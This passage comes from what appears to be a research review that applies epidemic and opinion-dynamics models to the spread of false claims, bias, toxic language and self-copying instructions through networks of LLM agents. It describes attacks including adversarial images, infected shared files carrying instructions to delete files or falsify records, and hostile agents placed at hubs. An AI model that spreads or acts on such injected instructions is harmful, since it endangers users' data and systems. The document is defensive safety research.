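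The paper reports results ranging from no spread to 83% of agents, but this range reflects changes in the agents' personalities and in who started the rumours and posted most often, as well as changes in the network. In a network with hubs, all four rumours spread widely when the best-connected agents both started them and posted most. The spread was limited when the agents for both roles were chosen at random.

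The measure of infection is also flawed, because every agent's prompt listed all four rumours and asked how far it believed them. An agent could therefore report believing in the dinosaur even if no friend had mentioned it. Telling these agents apart from those that caught the rumour would require a run in which nobody planted a rumour.

The number of agents repeating a claim may matter more than the shape of the network. In *Colosseum* (2026), several hostile agents in a group scheduling meetings repeatedly broadcast the same false claim about one agent, such as that it was away all week. The networks tested included a complete graph, a path, a star and three kinds of random network. On most of them, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of hostile agents. The group's schedule suffered less than the spread of the belief might suggest.

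### Attacks on hubs

Tests of hubs give more consistent results. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how the shape of a network affects the spread of misinformation, bias and other harmful information. They found that star networks were more susceptible to attack, and that measures designed for agent networks tracked safety better than standard measures from graph theory.

In the bias experiment's star network, the effect of replacing an agent's response depended heavily on the agent's position. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced the first response of the central Qwen3-8B agent, about 27% of the outer agents' decisions changed, as did 22% of the centre's own final decisions. Replacing the responses of one, two or three outer agents changed almost none of the centre's decisions, while replacing all four changed 13.5%.

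Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested hubs in populations of 10,000 agents. Because querying a language model for every decision would have cost too much, the researchers used tables extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The tables gave the probability that a model would choose each of two words, given its last five interactions. Pairs of agents tried to say the same word, and over time most populations settled on one. The words came from a test of stereotypes, but the experiment measured agreement on a word, not the spread of harmful content.

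Once a population had settled on a word, the researchers added committed agents that always said the other one. They looked for the smallest share of such agents that overturned the convention in at least half the runs. In a network with strong hubs, the median share was 2.6% if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links.

The hubs' advantage comes largely from how often they talk. The best-connected agents had about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, and an agent's share of conversations was proportional to its links. Committed agents at the best-connected 2.6% of positions therefore filled about 17% of the places in conversations (2.6% × 55/8.6). When committed agents were placed at random, 16% of agents filled 16% of the places. The least-connected 35% had just over four links each and filled about 17%. The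 three thresholds are therefore nearly the same when measured as shares of the places in conversations. These are medians of widely varying results, but they suggest that an operator should look at an agent's share of the messages as well as its number of links.

Passaro and colleagues also compared dense and sparse networks with the committed agents placed at random. For Phi-4, committed agents had to make up 29% of a fully connected network to overturn the population's preferred word, but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, the share needed rose from 24% to 31%. With three of the four models, agreement first formed fastest in the fully connected network, and it took up to 12 times as long with four neighbours per agent. A dense network can therefore help a convention spread faster at first but make it harder to overturn later.

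### Reproduction numbers without a count of infections

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) appears to test the epidemic threshold directly. Six agents, running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds under attacks that introduced or favoured false claims. The reported R0 was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a fully connected network and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have most of the links. On these figures, false claims would die out only in the ring.

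But the numbers do not come from counting how many agents each infected agent went on to infect. Jamshidi first models the chance that agent i adopts a claim from agent j as

P_ij = σ(β₁ × confidence of j − β₂ × disagreement between i and j + β₃ × structural influence)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. R0 is then the sum of these chances over all pairs, divided by the number of agents. The formula includes a term for an agent's influence in the graph, so it partly assumes the effect of topology that it is supposed to measure.

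The formula also implies that the chance of adoption per link was much lower in the fully connected network than in the ring. If each agent in the ring read two others, an R0 of 0.86 means an average chance of 0.43 per link. In the fully connected network, where each agent had five links, an R0 of 1.13 means an average chance of 0.23. At the ring's rate, the full network would have had an R0 of 2.15. Dilution could explain the drop, but so could the way the model scores disagreement and influence.

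Some of the values are hard to reconcile. R0 without an attack is 0.34 in one set of results and 0.04 in another. A single agent also has an R0 of 0.34, although it has no other agent to infect. The average cascade size under the strongest attack is 7.6, which can't be a number of agents if the group had its usual six.

The share of claims that were false is a more direct measure. It was 9.1% in the ring, 12.6% in the fully connected network and 13.9% in the scale-free one. An automatic checker identified the false claims, and agreed with human judgements on about 93% of a sample of 1,000. These results support the ranking of the three networks, but not the conclusion that the ring is below an epidemic threshold and the others are above it. False claims became 18% more common in the ring between the first and last rounds, though the attacks may have caused the increase.

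Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, reports an even sharper contrast, in which a chain suppressed contagion and a fully connected network produced a cascade. Three DeepSeek agents judged one another's answers, and each adjusted how often it used five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step. The experiment therefore studied the spread of preferences, not harmful content. Liu measured contagion between two agents by how far one agent's strategy weights had moved after 20 rounds of judging by the other. This distance is positive even if the agent moves away from the judge's preference.

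When Liu replaced the judges' decisions with coin flips, the weights moved by similar amounts. In one comparison, they moved by an average of 0.134 with coin flips and 0.202 with real judges (p = 0.180). In a second, they moved slightly more with coin flips, by 0.169 against 0.149 (p = 0.589). Neither difference was statistically significant.

The contrast between the networks comes mostly from the arithmetic. For the chain, Liu multiplied the effects along the links (0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191 = 0.0055), and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with each link. For the full network, Liu put the same kind of effects into a matrix, with 1s on the diagonal for each agent's effect on itself. The spectral radius of such a matrix exceeds 1 whenever all the other entries are positive, so even the coin flips gave about 1.19.

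Liu acknowledges that a value above 1 is automatic and relies instead on how large the value is, which was 1.39 for the real judges. In a separate run in the full network, the diversity of strategies fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. But the agents started with equal weights on all five strategies, which is the most diverse mix possible, so any drift in the weights would have reduced diversity.

### More links or more messages?

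Most of these experiments changed the number of messages along with the number of links.

| Study | Did denser networks carry more messages? | Where the content had most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Yes, one false report per link | Complete graph for first infections |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, agents read more answers | Full network |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Yes, and agents decided more often | Chain and cycle |
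| Hu and colleagues | Yes, the same posts had more readers | Sparse small-world network |
| Jamshidi | Yes, agents read more answers | Scale-free network |
| Liu | Yes, each agent had more judges | No reliable difference |
| Passaro and colleagues | No, conversations per round were fixed | Sparse networks, for most models |

In the last row, "effect" means overturning an established word with randomly placed agents. That experiment shows that density can matter even when the number of conversations stays the same. The other experiments can't separate density from the number of conversations, so they don't test whether fixing the amount of communication would remove the effect of density on the start of an outbreak.

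The number of messages can't fully explain these results, because adding messages helped the harmful content in some experiments and hindered it in others. It also matters whether agents respond to the number of infected neighbours or to their share. Suppose an agent adopts a claim once at least half of its neighbours repeat it. In a cycle of six agents, one infected agent converts both of its neighbours, because each of them has only two neighbours. In a complete graph of six, it converts nobody, because every agent has five neighbours and only one is infected. If instead each exposure has the same independent chance of converting an agent, the infected agent causes more infections on average in the complete graph.

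Network shape also affects whether agents notice that a task is harmful. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared groups of agents on harmful requests, without planting an infected agent. On OS-Harm, which tests agents that operate computers, the harmful-task rate was 4.5% for a single agent, 9.1% for a star, 13.6% for a mesh and 15.9% for a chain. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, the mesh had a lower rate than the single agent's 10%. The mesh refused 78% of the requests at the planning stage, apparently because its agents could see the whole task. In a chain, an agent may see only a harmless-looking piece of the task and pass the result on. An epidemic model that tracks only exposure to harmful messages would not capture this.

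## Is one exposure enough, or do agents need several?

One exposure is enough for some content, but agents often adopt a doubtful claim only after several peers have endorsed it. SIR, SIS and SI models leave out this second case because they assume simple contagion, in which every exposure has the same independent chance of infecting the reader. In complex contagion, an agent needs reinforcement from several neighbours. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) gives gossip and job tips as human examples of simple contagion, and costly or risky behaviour as examples of complex contagion.

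Suppose the transmission probability p is 0.2. With m infected neighbours, simple contagion infects an agent with probability 1 − (1 − 0.2)^m. A strict two-neighbour rule works differently:

| Infected neighbours | Simple contagion, p = 0.2 | Two-neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1 |

Under simple contagion, each extra infected neighbour adds less to the probability of adoption than the one before (for example, 0.20, then 0.16, then 0.13). If the second or third neighbour adds more than the first, agents are responding to reinforcement. A plot of adoption against the number of infected neighbours is then S-shaped (sigmoid), starting flat, rising steeply and then levelling off.

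Under the two-neighbour rule, R0 also cannot predict whether harmful content will spread. A lone infected agent infects nobody, so R0 is 0, but two adjacent infected agents may infect a whole network.

### Why shortcuts can stop an outbreak

We can compare two hypothetical networks in which each agent has four links. One is a ring of 1,000 agents, each linked to the nearest two on each side, and the other is random. Two adjacent agents start out infected in the ring, and two linked agents start out infected in the random network. In both, every agent with enough infected neighbours becomes infected in the next round and never recovers.

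| Infected neighbours needed | Ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| One | All infected after 250 rounds | All infected after about 8 rounds |
| Two | All infected after 499 rounds | Nearly always stops at the first two |

If one infected neighbour is enough to infect an agent, long-range links carry the content to distant parts of the network and shorten the spread by hundreds of rounds. These links don't help when infection requires two infected neighbours. In the random network, the two infected agents have less than a 1% chance of sharing a neighbour, so each of their contacts almost always sees only one infected agent. In the ring, nearby agents share neighbours, so each new infection helps give another agent the second infected neighbour it needs.

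Real agents don't follow such a strict rule, and they may not copy human patterns of contagion either. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 30 classic social experiments. The best model had a net score of 0.847 when it predicted the direction of each effect, but only 0.453 when agents acted the experiment out.

Some evidence suggests that agreement between agents depends on whether their neighbours stay the same. Passaro and colleagues found two pairs of words on which fully connected Llama populations failed to agree. Some populations did agree in two kinds of network where agents had fairly even numbers of links. When the researchers preserved each agent's number of links but kept changing its partners, none of the 300 runs in each condition reached agreement.

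### An adoption curve for weather forecasts

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how adoption depends on the number of peers who believe a claim. They told an agent that k of its 10 peers had accepted the claim and that the others had not weighed in, then asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. A language model gives every possible next word a score. If the two answers score a and d, the chance of adoption is

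1/(1 + e^(d − a))

The researchers calculated this for every k from 0 to 10. The test claims were forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", which could not be checked against the model's training data and gave no moral grounds for refusal. They used Qwen2.5-3B, then repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and with claims about tomorrow's commute.

The curves were sigmoid. Banerjee and Moghaddas summarise each by its threshold, the number of peers at which the chance of adoption reaches 50%.

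| Claim | Mistral, temperature | Qwen, commute |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (22°C or 35 minutes) | 2.1 peers | 3.3 peers |
| Borderline (35°C or 3 hours) | 5.2 peers | 3.6 peers |
| Implausible (45°C or 6 hours) | 9.9 peers | 7.1 peers |

The source also mattered. Qwen needed 3 peers to accept a plausible temperature when the peers were professional meteorologists, and 9.4 when they were known for spreading rumours.

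The agent's assigned personality had an even stronger effect. Agents told to be sceptical never adopted the claim, while credulous ones adopted it after hearing of a single believer. A few lines of the prompt can therefore determine whether the same model is immune, needs several exposures or needs only one. Even the standard personality included the line "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". This nearly instructs the agent to follow complex contagion, so the sigmoid may partly come from the prompt.

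The threshold probably doesn't come only from an instruction in the prompt. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) gave agents no such instruction and told them what share of their peers disagreed with them on subjects such as green energy. The agents' likelihood of changing their answer still followed a sigmoid curve as that share rose. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, whereas a dissenting minority was enough for GPT-4o mini. With four neighbours, Gemini would need three dissenters and GPT-4o mini might need only one.

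Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents, with an average of six links each, and made 12% of them believe a forecast of 36°C. In each of 15 steps, every undecided agent learned how many of its neighbours believed the forecast and decided again whether to believe it. They ran the simulation 100 times for each network type.

| Model and claim | Believers at the end, clustered ring | Believers at the end, random network |
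|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen, commute | 62% | 48% |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction that complex contagion predicts. But the researchers deliberately chose marginally plausible claims, which might or might not spread. A more believable forecast would probably have reached almost everyone on both networks, and an absurd one almost nobody.

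Agents also had many chances to adopt. An agent with a 10% chance of adopting at each step has a 79% chance of adopting within 15 steps (1 − 0.9^15), even if no more of its neighbours convert. The threshold measured from a single question therefore overstates how many believing neighbours an agent needs during a long conversation.

### Why an established belief is hard to remove

In the SIS model, an infected agent recovers with the same probability γ whatever its neighbours believe. If γ instead falls as more neighbours carry the content, the population can show hysteresis: its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Suppose agents that all read one another adopt a claim once half of the others believe it, and drop it only when fewer than a fifth do. A consensus can then be prevented by keeping believers below half, but once it has formed, breaking it requires correcting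 more than 80% of the agents.

To test for this, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve. They told an agent that it believed the claim, told it how many of its peers still did, and asked it to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They then used both curves in networks of 30 agents and added "zealots", agents that never gave up the belief. They raised the share of zealots in stages from 0 to 40% and then lowered it back to 0.

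Establishing the belief took many zealots, but once everyone held it, removing the zealots made no difference. The area between the curves for adding and removing zealots was 0.067 for a plausible forecast and 0.252 for an implausible one. Since the zealot share ranged from 0 to 0.4, the second figure means that the share of believers was on average 63 percentage points higher while zealots were being removed than while they were being added (0.252/0.4). Implausible claims had the widest gap because they were the hardest to establish and nearly as hard to dislodge as plausible ones.

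This shows that silencing the source of a false belief may not end it. It doesn't show that correction would fail, because nobody gave the agents any evidence against the forecast or wiped their memories. They saw only the opinions of their peers, who by then all agreed.

### The number of neighbours or the share?

Banerjee and Moghaddas rescaled the number of each agent's believing neighbours to a number out of ten, so one believer among six neighbours counted roughly as two among ten. This assumes that agents respond only to the share of their neighbours who believe. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested that assumption and found it wrong for agents running Mistral 7B.

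In one study, researchers showed an agent one of four political posts, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it. They asked 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post. When 2 of 10 accounts supported a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 did, the agent shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post.

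Multiplying the share needed for a 50% chance by the number of contacts shows that the agents weren't simply counting, either:

| Contacts | Share needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Compared with a poorly connected agent, a well-connected one needs more of its contacts to share a post before it does too, but those contacts are a smaller fraction of the total. An adoption curve measured with ten peers may therefore be wrong for an agent with three or a hundred. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for 155 contacts to every agent. Posts took off from the smallest starting group on every network when the curve was based on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, but barely spread when it was based on the number.

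For agents with few contacts, whether a post spread by simple or complex contagion could depend on its wording. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time, but none of the other three posts more than 23% of the time. In a sparse network of 1,000 agents averaging two links each, the gun post's reach jumped to about 73% of agents once the starting group of sharers made up 1.6% of the network. The reach of the other posts grew only gradually as the starting group grew. Most agents in such a network have only one or two contacts, so a post can't spread far unless one sharer is often enough to get an agent to share it.

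Repeated exposure needs a further step. Let f(j, k) be the chance of sharing when j of k contacts have done so. If the agent decides afresh each time another contact shares the post, its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If f is always 0.2, this gives 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49 after one, two and three contacts. If f is 0.05 for the first contact, 0.30 for the second and 0.80 for the third, it gives 0.05, 0.34 and 0.87. Simple contagion is the special case where f is constant, so a model can use the measured values of f without deciding in advance which kind of contagion applies.

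These posts expressed political opinions and were not chosen as harmful content. The prompt also told agents to maximise engagement, which presumably made them more willing to share than a cautious assistant would be.

### Do models need less persuasion than people?

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose which energy policy to support and which messaging app to switch to, two tasks that people had already completed. Each model impersonated the human participants, 277 in the first task and 284 in the second, using details such as their age, education and income. The options differed in attributes such as cost or features, and in the share of other people who had already chosen them.

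The researchers used these choices to estimate how attractive each option was on its merits, v, how attractive it was to choose nothing, u, and how much weight the share of adopters carried, w. A person or agent adopts when v + w × share exceeds u, so the threshold is

(u − v)/w

Doubling the weight an agent gives to others' choices halves its threshold for adoption. If the threshold falls from 40% to 20%, an agent with four neighbours needs only one of them to adopt instead of two, so the contagion changes from complex to simple.

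All five models had lower thresholds than people in both tasks. For energy policies, other people's support was the least important of the six attributes to the human participants, at 13% of total importance. It accounted for 51% with GPT-3.5, 32% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 24% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 12% with GPT-5 mini. Even so, GPT-5 mini's choices responded more strongly to a given change in support than people's did.

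Feng and colleagues put these thresholds into simulated networks. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents raised support for energy policies by a factor of 1.14 and adoption of messaging apps by a factor of 2.22. This suggests models of human contagion would underestimate spread among agents. However, nobody in the experiment interacted, and supporting a hypothetical policy is very different from accepting a lie or joining in abuse.

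### Beliefs that move by degrees

An agent may also become somewhat more confident in a false answer without adopting it outright. Opinion models describe this with a number between 0 and 1 for each agent instead of an infected or healthy state. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, agents average their neighbours' views but hold partly to their own:

b_i(t+1) = η × b_i(0) + (1 − η) × [μ × b_i(t) + (1 − μ) × (weighted average of neighbours' beliefs)]

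Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief in round t, η is its attachment to its first opinion, and μ is its reluctance to move from its current one. Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0 in the false answer, and its only neighbour is a hostile agent whose belief is fixed at 1. With η = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the agent's belief rises to 0.40, then 0.56, then 0.62, and settles at 0.67. With η = 0 it would approach 1. One hostile neighbour can therefore be enough, but only if the agent is exposed to it repeatedly.

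*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to groups of four to eight agents discussing multiple-choice questions, with one agent defending a wrong answer. The agents ran on six language models and reported a probability for each answer in every round. The fitted equation explained 85–98% of the variation in these probabilities over ten rounds. When fitted only up to round 7, it explained 77–97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10.

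The model also predicts which attacker positions are most dangerous. With six agents and the values of η and μ above, the attacker's opinion makes up 72% of the group's final average if the attacker is the hub of a star, 40% if the network is fully connected, and 29% if the attacker is an outer agent in a star. In the experiments, attackers in these positions turned 65%, 33% and 24% of initially correct answers wrong, respectively. Only the matching order supports the model, because the two sets of figures measure different things and the example's values are arbitrary.

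The good fit is less impressive than it looks because beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change might also have done well in the last three rounds. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, avoided this problem by predicting the changes between rounds. When three agents discussed medical diagnoses, the Friedkin-Johnsen model explained only 4–12% of the variation in these changes in unseen runs.

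Some agents' confidence in the correct diagnosis also rose above the highest starting level among them, which averaging can't produce. Pokharel and Dantu explain this by giving each agent a hidden "anchor", an opinion that differs from its first answer. Adding anchors raised the explained variation from 4% to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B, but made no real difference for Qwen3 32B and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

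*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger experiment, in which 30 agents debated climate change, vaccines and gun control. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which gives weight to agents' first opinions, did no better than plain averaging, and that weight never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one opinion shared by all the agents cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. With Llama 3.1, this pull was so strong that neighbours' opinions had almost no effect.

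Researchers using an epidemic model could easily mistake such a pull for contagion, because the number of "infected" agents would rise even if the agents couldn't read one another's output.

### Which account suits which content?

Simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough, is the natural starting model for unsafe plans and self-copying instructions, because one message can contain everything the next agent needs. Wu and colleagues' agents often took a prohibited action after a single unsafe history, so repeated exposure might make this more likely but isn't necessary.

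Simple contagion, complex contagion and opinion models can each describe how false claims spread. Niu and colleagues' agents accepted a single report if it seemed more reliable than their own source, so the claim spread by simple contagion among the agents that could be misled. Complex contagion suits implausible claims when agents can see how many others agree. An opinion model fits better when agents debate for several rounds and report how confident they are, provided it accounts for the language model's own biases.

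We lack the evidence to say whether toxic language spreads after one exposure or only after several. The Reddit experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that one hostile agent can be enough, but neither they nor Fidone and colleagues measured how the chance of a toxic reply depends on the number of toxic neighbours.

The belief experiments can't fill this gap, because they gave agents a count of their peers' opinions instead of messages to read. The wording of an insult may provoke a reply even if no one else joins in. A direct test would keep the length of a thread fixed and vary how many of its messages were hostile and how many different agents wrote them. If one hostile neighbour produced a toxic reply 20% of the time, two should do so about 36% of the time under simple contagion. A much higher figure would be evidence of reinforcement, and a lower one would suggest that agents disengage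 or try to calm the exchange.

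## How fast does content that copies itself spread?

Content that makes its reader pass it on can infect almost every agent within a few dozen rounds if the agents keep meeting new partners. When infected agents had few readers, the number of cases grew at a steady pace instead of multiplying. The experiments below all used self-copying content, with payloads ranging from a soft-drink preference to harmful commands.

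### Random pairs and exponential growth

*Agent Smith* gave an early demonstration of exponential spread in 2024. It simulated agents chatting in pairs, where one image could trigger a harmful sentence. In each round, a random half of the agents each picked an image from memory and asked their partner a question about it. The partner answered and stored the image, so infection could spread only from questioner to answerer.

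Let x be the share of agents that carry the image. A chat creates a new carrier if the questioner has the image, the answerer doesn't and transmission succeeds, which has probability p·x·(1 − x). There is one chat for every two agents, and carriers lose the image with probability γ, so

x(t+1) = (1 − γ)·x(t) + p·x(t)·(1 − x(t))/2

This is the SIS model with random mixing. An agent asks questions in half the rounds, so the transmission rate β is p/2 and R0 is p/(2γ).

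While x is small, it multiplies by 1 + p/2 − γ each round. If transmission always succeeds and nobody forgets, that is growth of 50% a round. Later, carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and growth slows. In continuous time the result is a logistic curve:

x(t) = x* / [1 + (x*/x(0) − 1)·e^(−(p/2 − γ)t)], where x* = 1 − 2γ/p

The share of agents carrying the image rises exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at x*. With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, R0 is 4 and 75% of agents end up carrying the image. If p is no more than 2γ, R0 is at most 1 and the image dies out.

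Starting from one carrier among N agents, the time to reach a given share is

T = (ln N + constant)/(p/2 − γ)

The constant depends on the target share, p and γ, but not on N. The time grows with the logarithm of the population because every round multiplies the number of carriers by about the same factor. Each thousandfold increase in population therefore adds about the same number of rounds. With p = 1 and γ = 0, the round-by-round equation reaches 90% of 256 agents in 17 rounds, a million agents in 38 and a billion in 55. *Agent Smith* gives about 14 extra rounds for going from a million agents to a billion, rather than 17, because its continuous curve initially grows by 65% a round instead of 50%. An attacker who could infect only one agent per round would need a million rounds to infect a million agents.

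In the simulations, the harmful sentence spread about as fast as the equation predicts. In the easier of two settings with 256 agents, 94% had produced it at least once by round 16. In the largest simulation, with a million agents, almost all had done so before round 32. To save computation, the researchers started that run with 1,024 carriers rather than the single infected agent described in the paper's summary. At 50% growth a round, getting from one carrier to 1,024 would have taken about 17 more rounds.

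### Where the speed comes from

This speed depends on several assumptions. Every agent chats in every round with a partner drawn at random from the whole population, so carriers rarely meet an agent that is already infected until late in the outbreak. Each transmission also copies the image exactly, so the twentieth carrier in a chain is as infectious as the first. Toxic language, by contrast, tends to fade as it passes through several agents. The equation also gives all agents the same p. The researchers relaxed this last assumption by mixing two models in one population. Nearly all agents still became infected, but the researchers had designed the image to work on both models.

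Slow forgetting also helps the content spread. When the researchers cut each agent's memory from ten images to two, the share of agents producing the sentence in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%, depending on the version of the image.

With room for only two images, each one should last about four rounds, which makes γ about 1/4. The formula for x* then limits the outbreak to 50% of agents even if every transmission succeeds, but the share producing the sentence passed 90% at about round 23. This is probably because once most agents are carriers, the newer images that push out an old copy are usually copies themselves. Recovery therefore becomes rarer as the content spreads, and a model with a constant γ underestimates how many agents it will reach.

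A high transmission probability did not guarantee harm. In some runs with weaker versions of the image, carriers kept passing it on but few produced the harmful sentence. An epidemic model of the image would have predicted a large outbreak in those runs, even though a test for the exact sentence would have found only a small one. Some carriers wrote something close to the sentence, which the test didn't count.

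### Files shared among 30 agents

Few agents meet a random stranger every round. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, studied personal assistants that never message one another. Each assistant has a private memory and reads or writes files when its user asks, so content can pass between assistants only through files that people share. The largest experiment used three simulated communities of 30 people, with three infected files planted in each. The researchers ran each community once with each of four models, for 12 runs of just over 50 time steps each.

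They worked out who infected whom from the files each agent had read before it became infected. This let them count R directly, unlike Jamshidi, who calculated it from a formula for adoption.

| Model | Agents infected | R for agents infected by step 15 | R for agents infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
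| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

R fell below 1 as the agents ran out of others to infect, as it does in the SIR model. The early values are imprecise because each is based on only 19 to 30 infected agents. A single Kimi agent infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be 1.4. The researchers also designed the sharing schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach every agent too easily. We therefore can't infer what R would be in a real office from an R above 1 in these communities.

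The number of infected agents rose roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. In *Agent Smith*'s random chats, each new carrier has its own chat partners, so risky contacts increase with the number of carriers. Here, the rate of contact depended on people's requests, which gave a community about 190 tasks over 60 steps, or roughly three per step across all 30 agents. This number didn't rise as more agents were infected. As infected files became more common, fewer clean agents were left to read them, and the two changes partly cancelled out.

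In smaller trials, with 3 to 12 agents, clean agents were usually less likely to come across an infected file than to adopt its content after reading it. When a clean agent read a file, the chance that the file was infected ranged from 18% to 55% across the four models. Agents that read an infected file adopted the content 69% to 100% of the time. Clean agents came across fewer infected files partly because infected agents left the content out of many of the files they wrote. Luna and Kimi included it about half as often as the other two models.

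Nine measures of the small communities' size, activity and network shape were almost unrelated to how far the content spread, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07. Network structure may still matter, because the researchers built every community so that the content could reach everyone, which excluded networks that would have stopped it.

Growth that was steady among 30 agents might not be steady among 30,000. With only 30 agents, three initial carriers can multiply just tenfold before no clean agents are left. Infected agents also took a median of ten steps to cause a new infection, so a run had time for only about five generations. At the average early R of 1.66, cases would double only about every 14 steps, even with an unlimited supply of clean agents. A larger community with the same R could have a long but slow exponential phase.

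### Superspreading

Of the 318 infected agents in the 12 runs, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Epidemiologists call this superspreading. Some agents became infected too late to pass anything on, but this explains only part of the pattern. Among agents infected by step 30, 43% still infected no others, and the top 20% of spreaders caused 62% of transmissions.

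To measure this inequality, epidemiologists use a dispersion parameter, θ, which is small when a few cases cause most infections. The chance that an infected agent infects nobody is then

(1 + R/θ)^(−θ)

For DeepSeek, R was about 1.6 and θ about 0.6, which gives a 46% chance that an agent passes the content to no one. If agents differed only by luck, θ would be very large and the chance would be e^(−1.6), or 20%. In a large population, an outbreak that starts from one agent would die out 71% of the time with DeepSeek's θ and 36% of the time with a very large θ. Superspreading therefore makes most outbreaks fail, but those that take off can grow suddenly when the content reaches an agent with many readers.

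The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly, and each was the most widely read agent in its run. Among agents with at least five tasks, those with many readers were about as likely to become infected as those with few (93% versus 92%). Readership did affect how much damage an agent did once infected, which is an argument for screening the most-read agents first. But superspreading isn't inevitable, since no Luna agent infected more than three others.

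Much of the spread came from files that stayed in use. In one DeepSeek run, a file written at step 5 infected 14 agents directly over the next 41 steps. Counting the agents infected downstream, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, an agent read an infected file without adopting the content, but three others read the same file later and adopted it. Those three and the agents downstream of them made up 25 of that run's 28 infections.

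An SIR model that tracks only agents would miss this, since it assumes that agents stop spreading the content once they resist or recover. A shared file can keep infecting readers whatever happens to the agent that wrote it. Resetting agents would raise their recovery rate, γ, but leave the files in circulation. A better model would also treat files as carriers, with their own recovery rate for deletion or cleaning. It could explain why one chain of infections in a GPT-OSS run stopped for 23 steps and then resumed.

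All these figures come from a version of the attack in which an outside service restored the full content at every hop. The researchers tested spread without this service only in the smaller communities and only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not among the four main models. In that test, one infected file led 21% of agents to store both the content and the instruction to pass it on, compared with 32–73% for the main models with the service. The content made a second hop in 30% of runs and a fourth in 5%. Agents mostly lost it by leaving it out of new files rather than by garbling it. R would probably be lower without the service, but we can't attribute the whole gap to the service because the models also differed.

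Content with more dangerous goals also spread less. When the goal was to weaken security or falsify records, the share of infected Luna agents in the smaller communities fell from 38% to 27%, and the share of chains reaching a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection rate fell only slightly, from 98% to 91%.

### Ideas passed along a chain

In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured whether content stays infectious over many hops without outside help. They ran the same number of meetings between infected and clean agents at every hop in the chains described earlier, so the share of meetings that ended in infection estimates the transmission probability p for each generation.

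Besides the beliefs described earlier, the team tested four kinds of instructions, from posting an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Later carriers infected about half, and p stayed roughly constant after the second hop. Agents usually copied the instructions word for word, which probably explains why the instructions didn't fade the way paraphrased toxic language did. Standard epidemic models therefore suit exact copies better than content that each agent retells.

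With p at one half, R0 exceeds 1 if each infected agent meets more than two clean ones. But p is an average, and it differed greatly between carriers. Most kept the content in a file that the system loaded at the start of every session, and they passed it on in 55% of meetings. The 12% that kept it elsewhere did so in only 17%, mainly because they never brought it up, so an agent can test positive for the content but rarely spread it.

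These measurements describe single meetings, not an outbreak. The researchers decided how many agents each carrier met, and the supply of clean agents never ran out. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the agents started with little to do except talk to the partner provided, could exchange ten or more messages and could edit their own standing instructions. Real encounters may be shorter and less frequent. When the agents had coding tasks, carriers often became distracted and failed to pass the content on.

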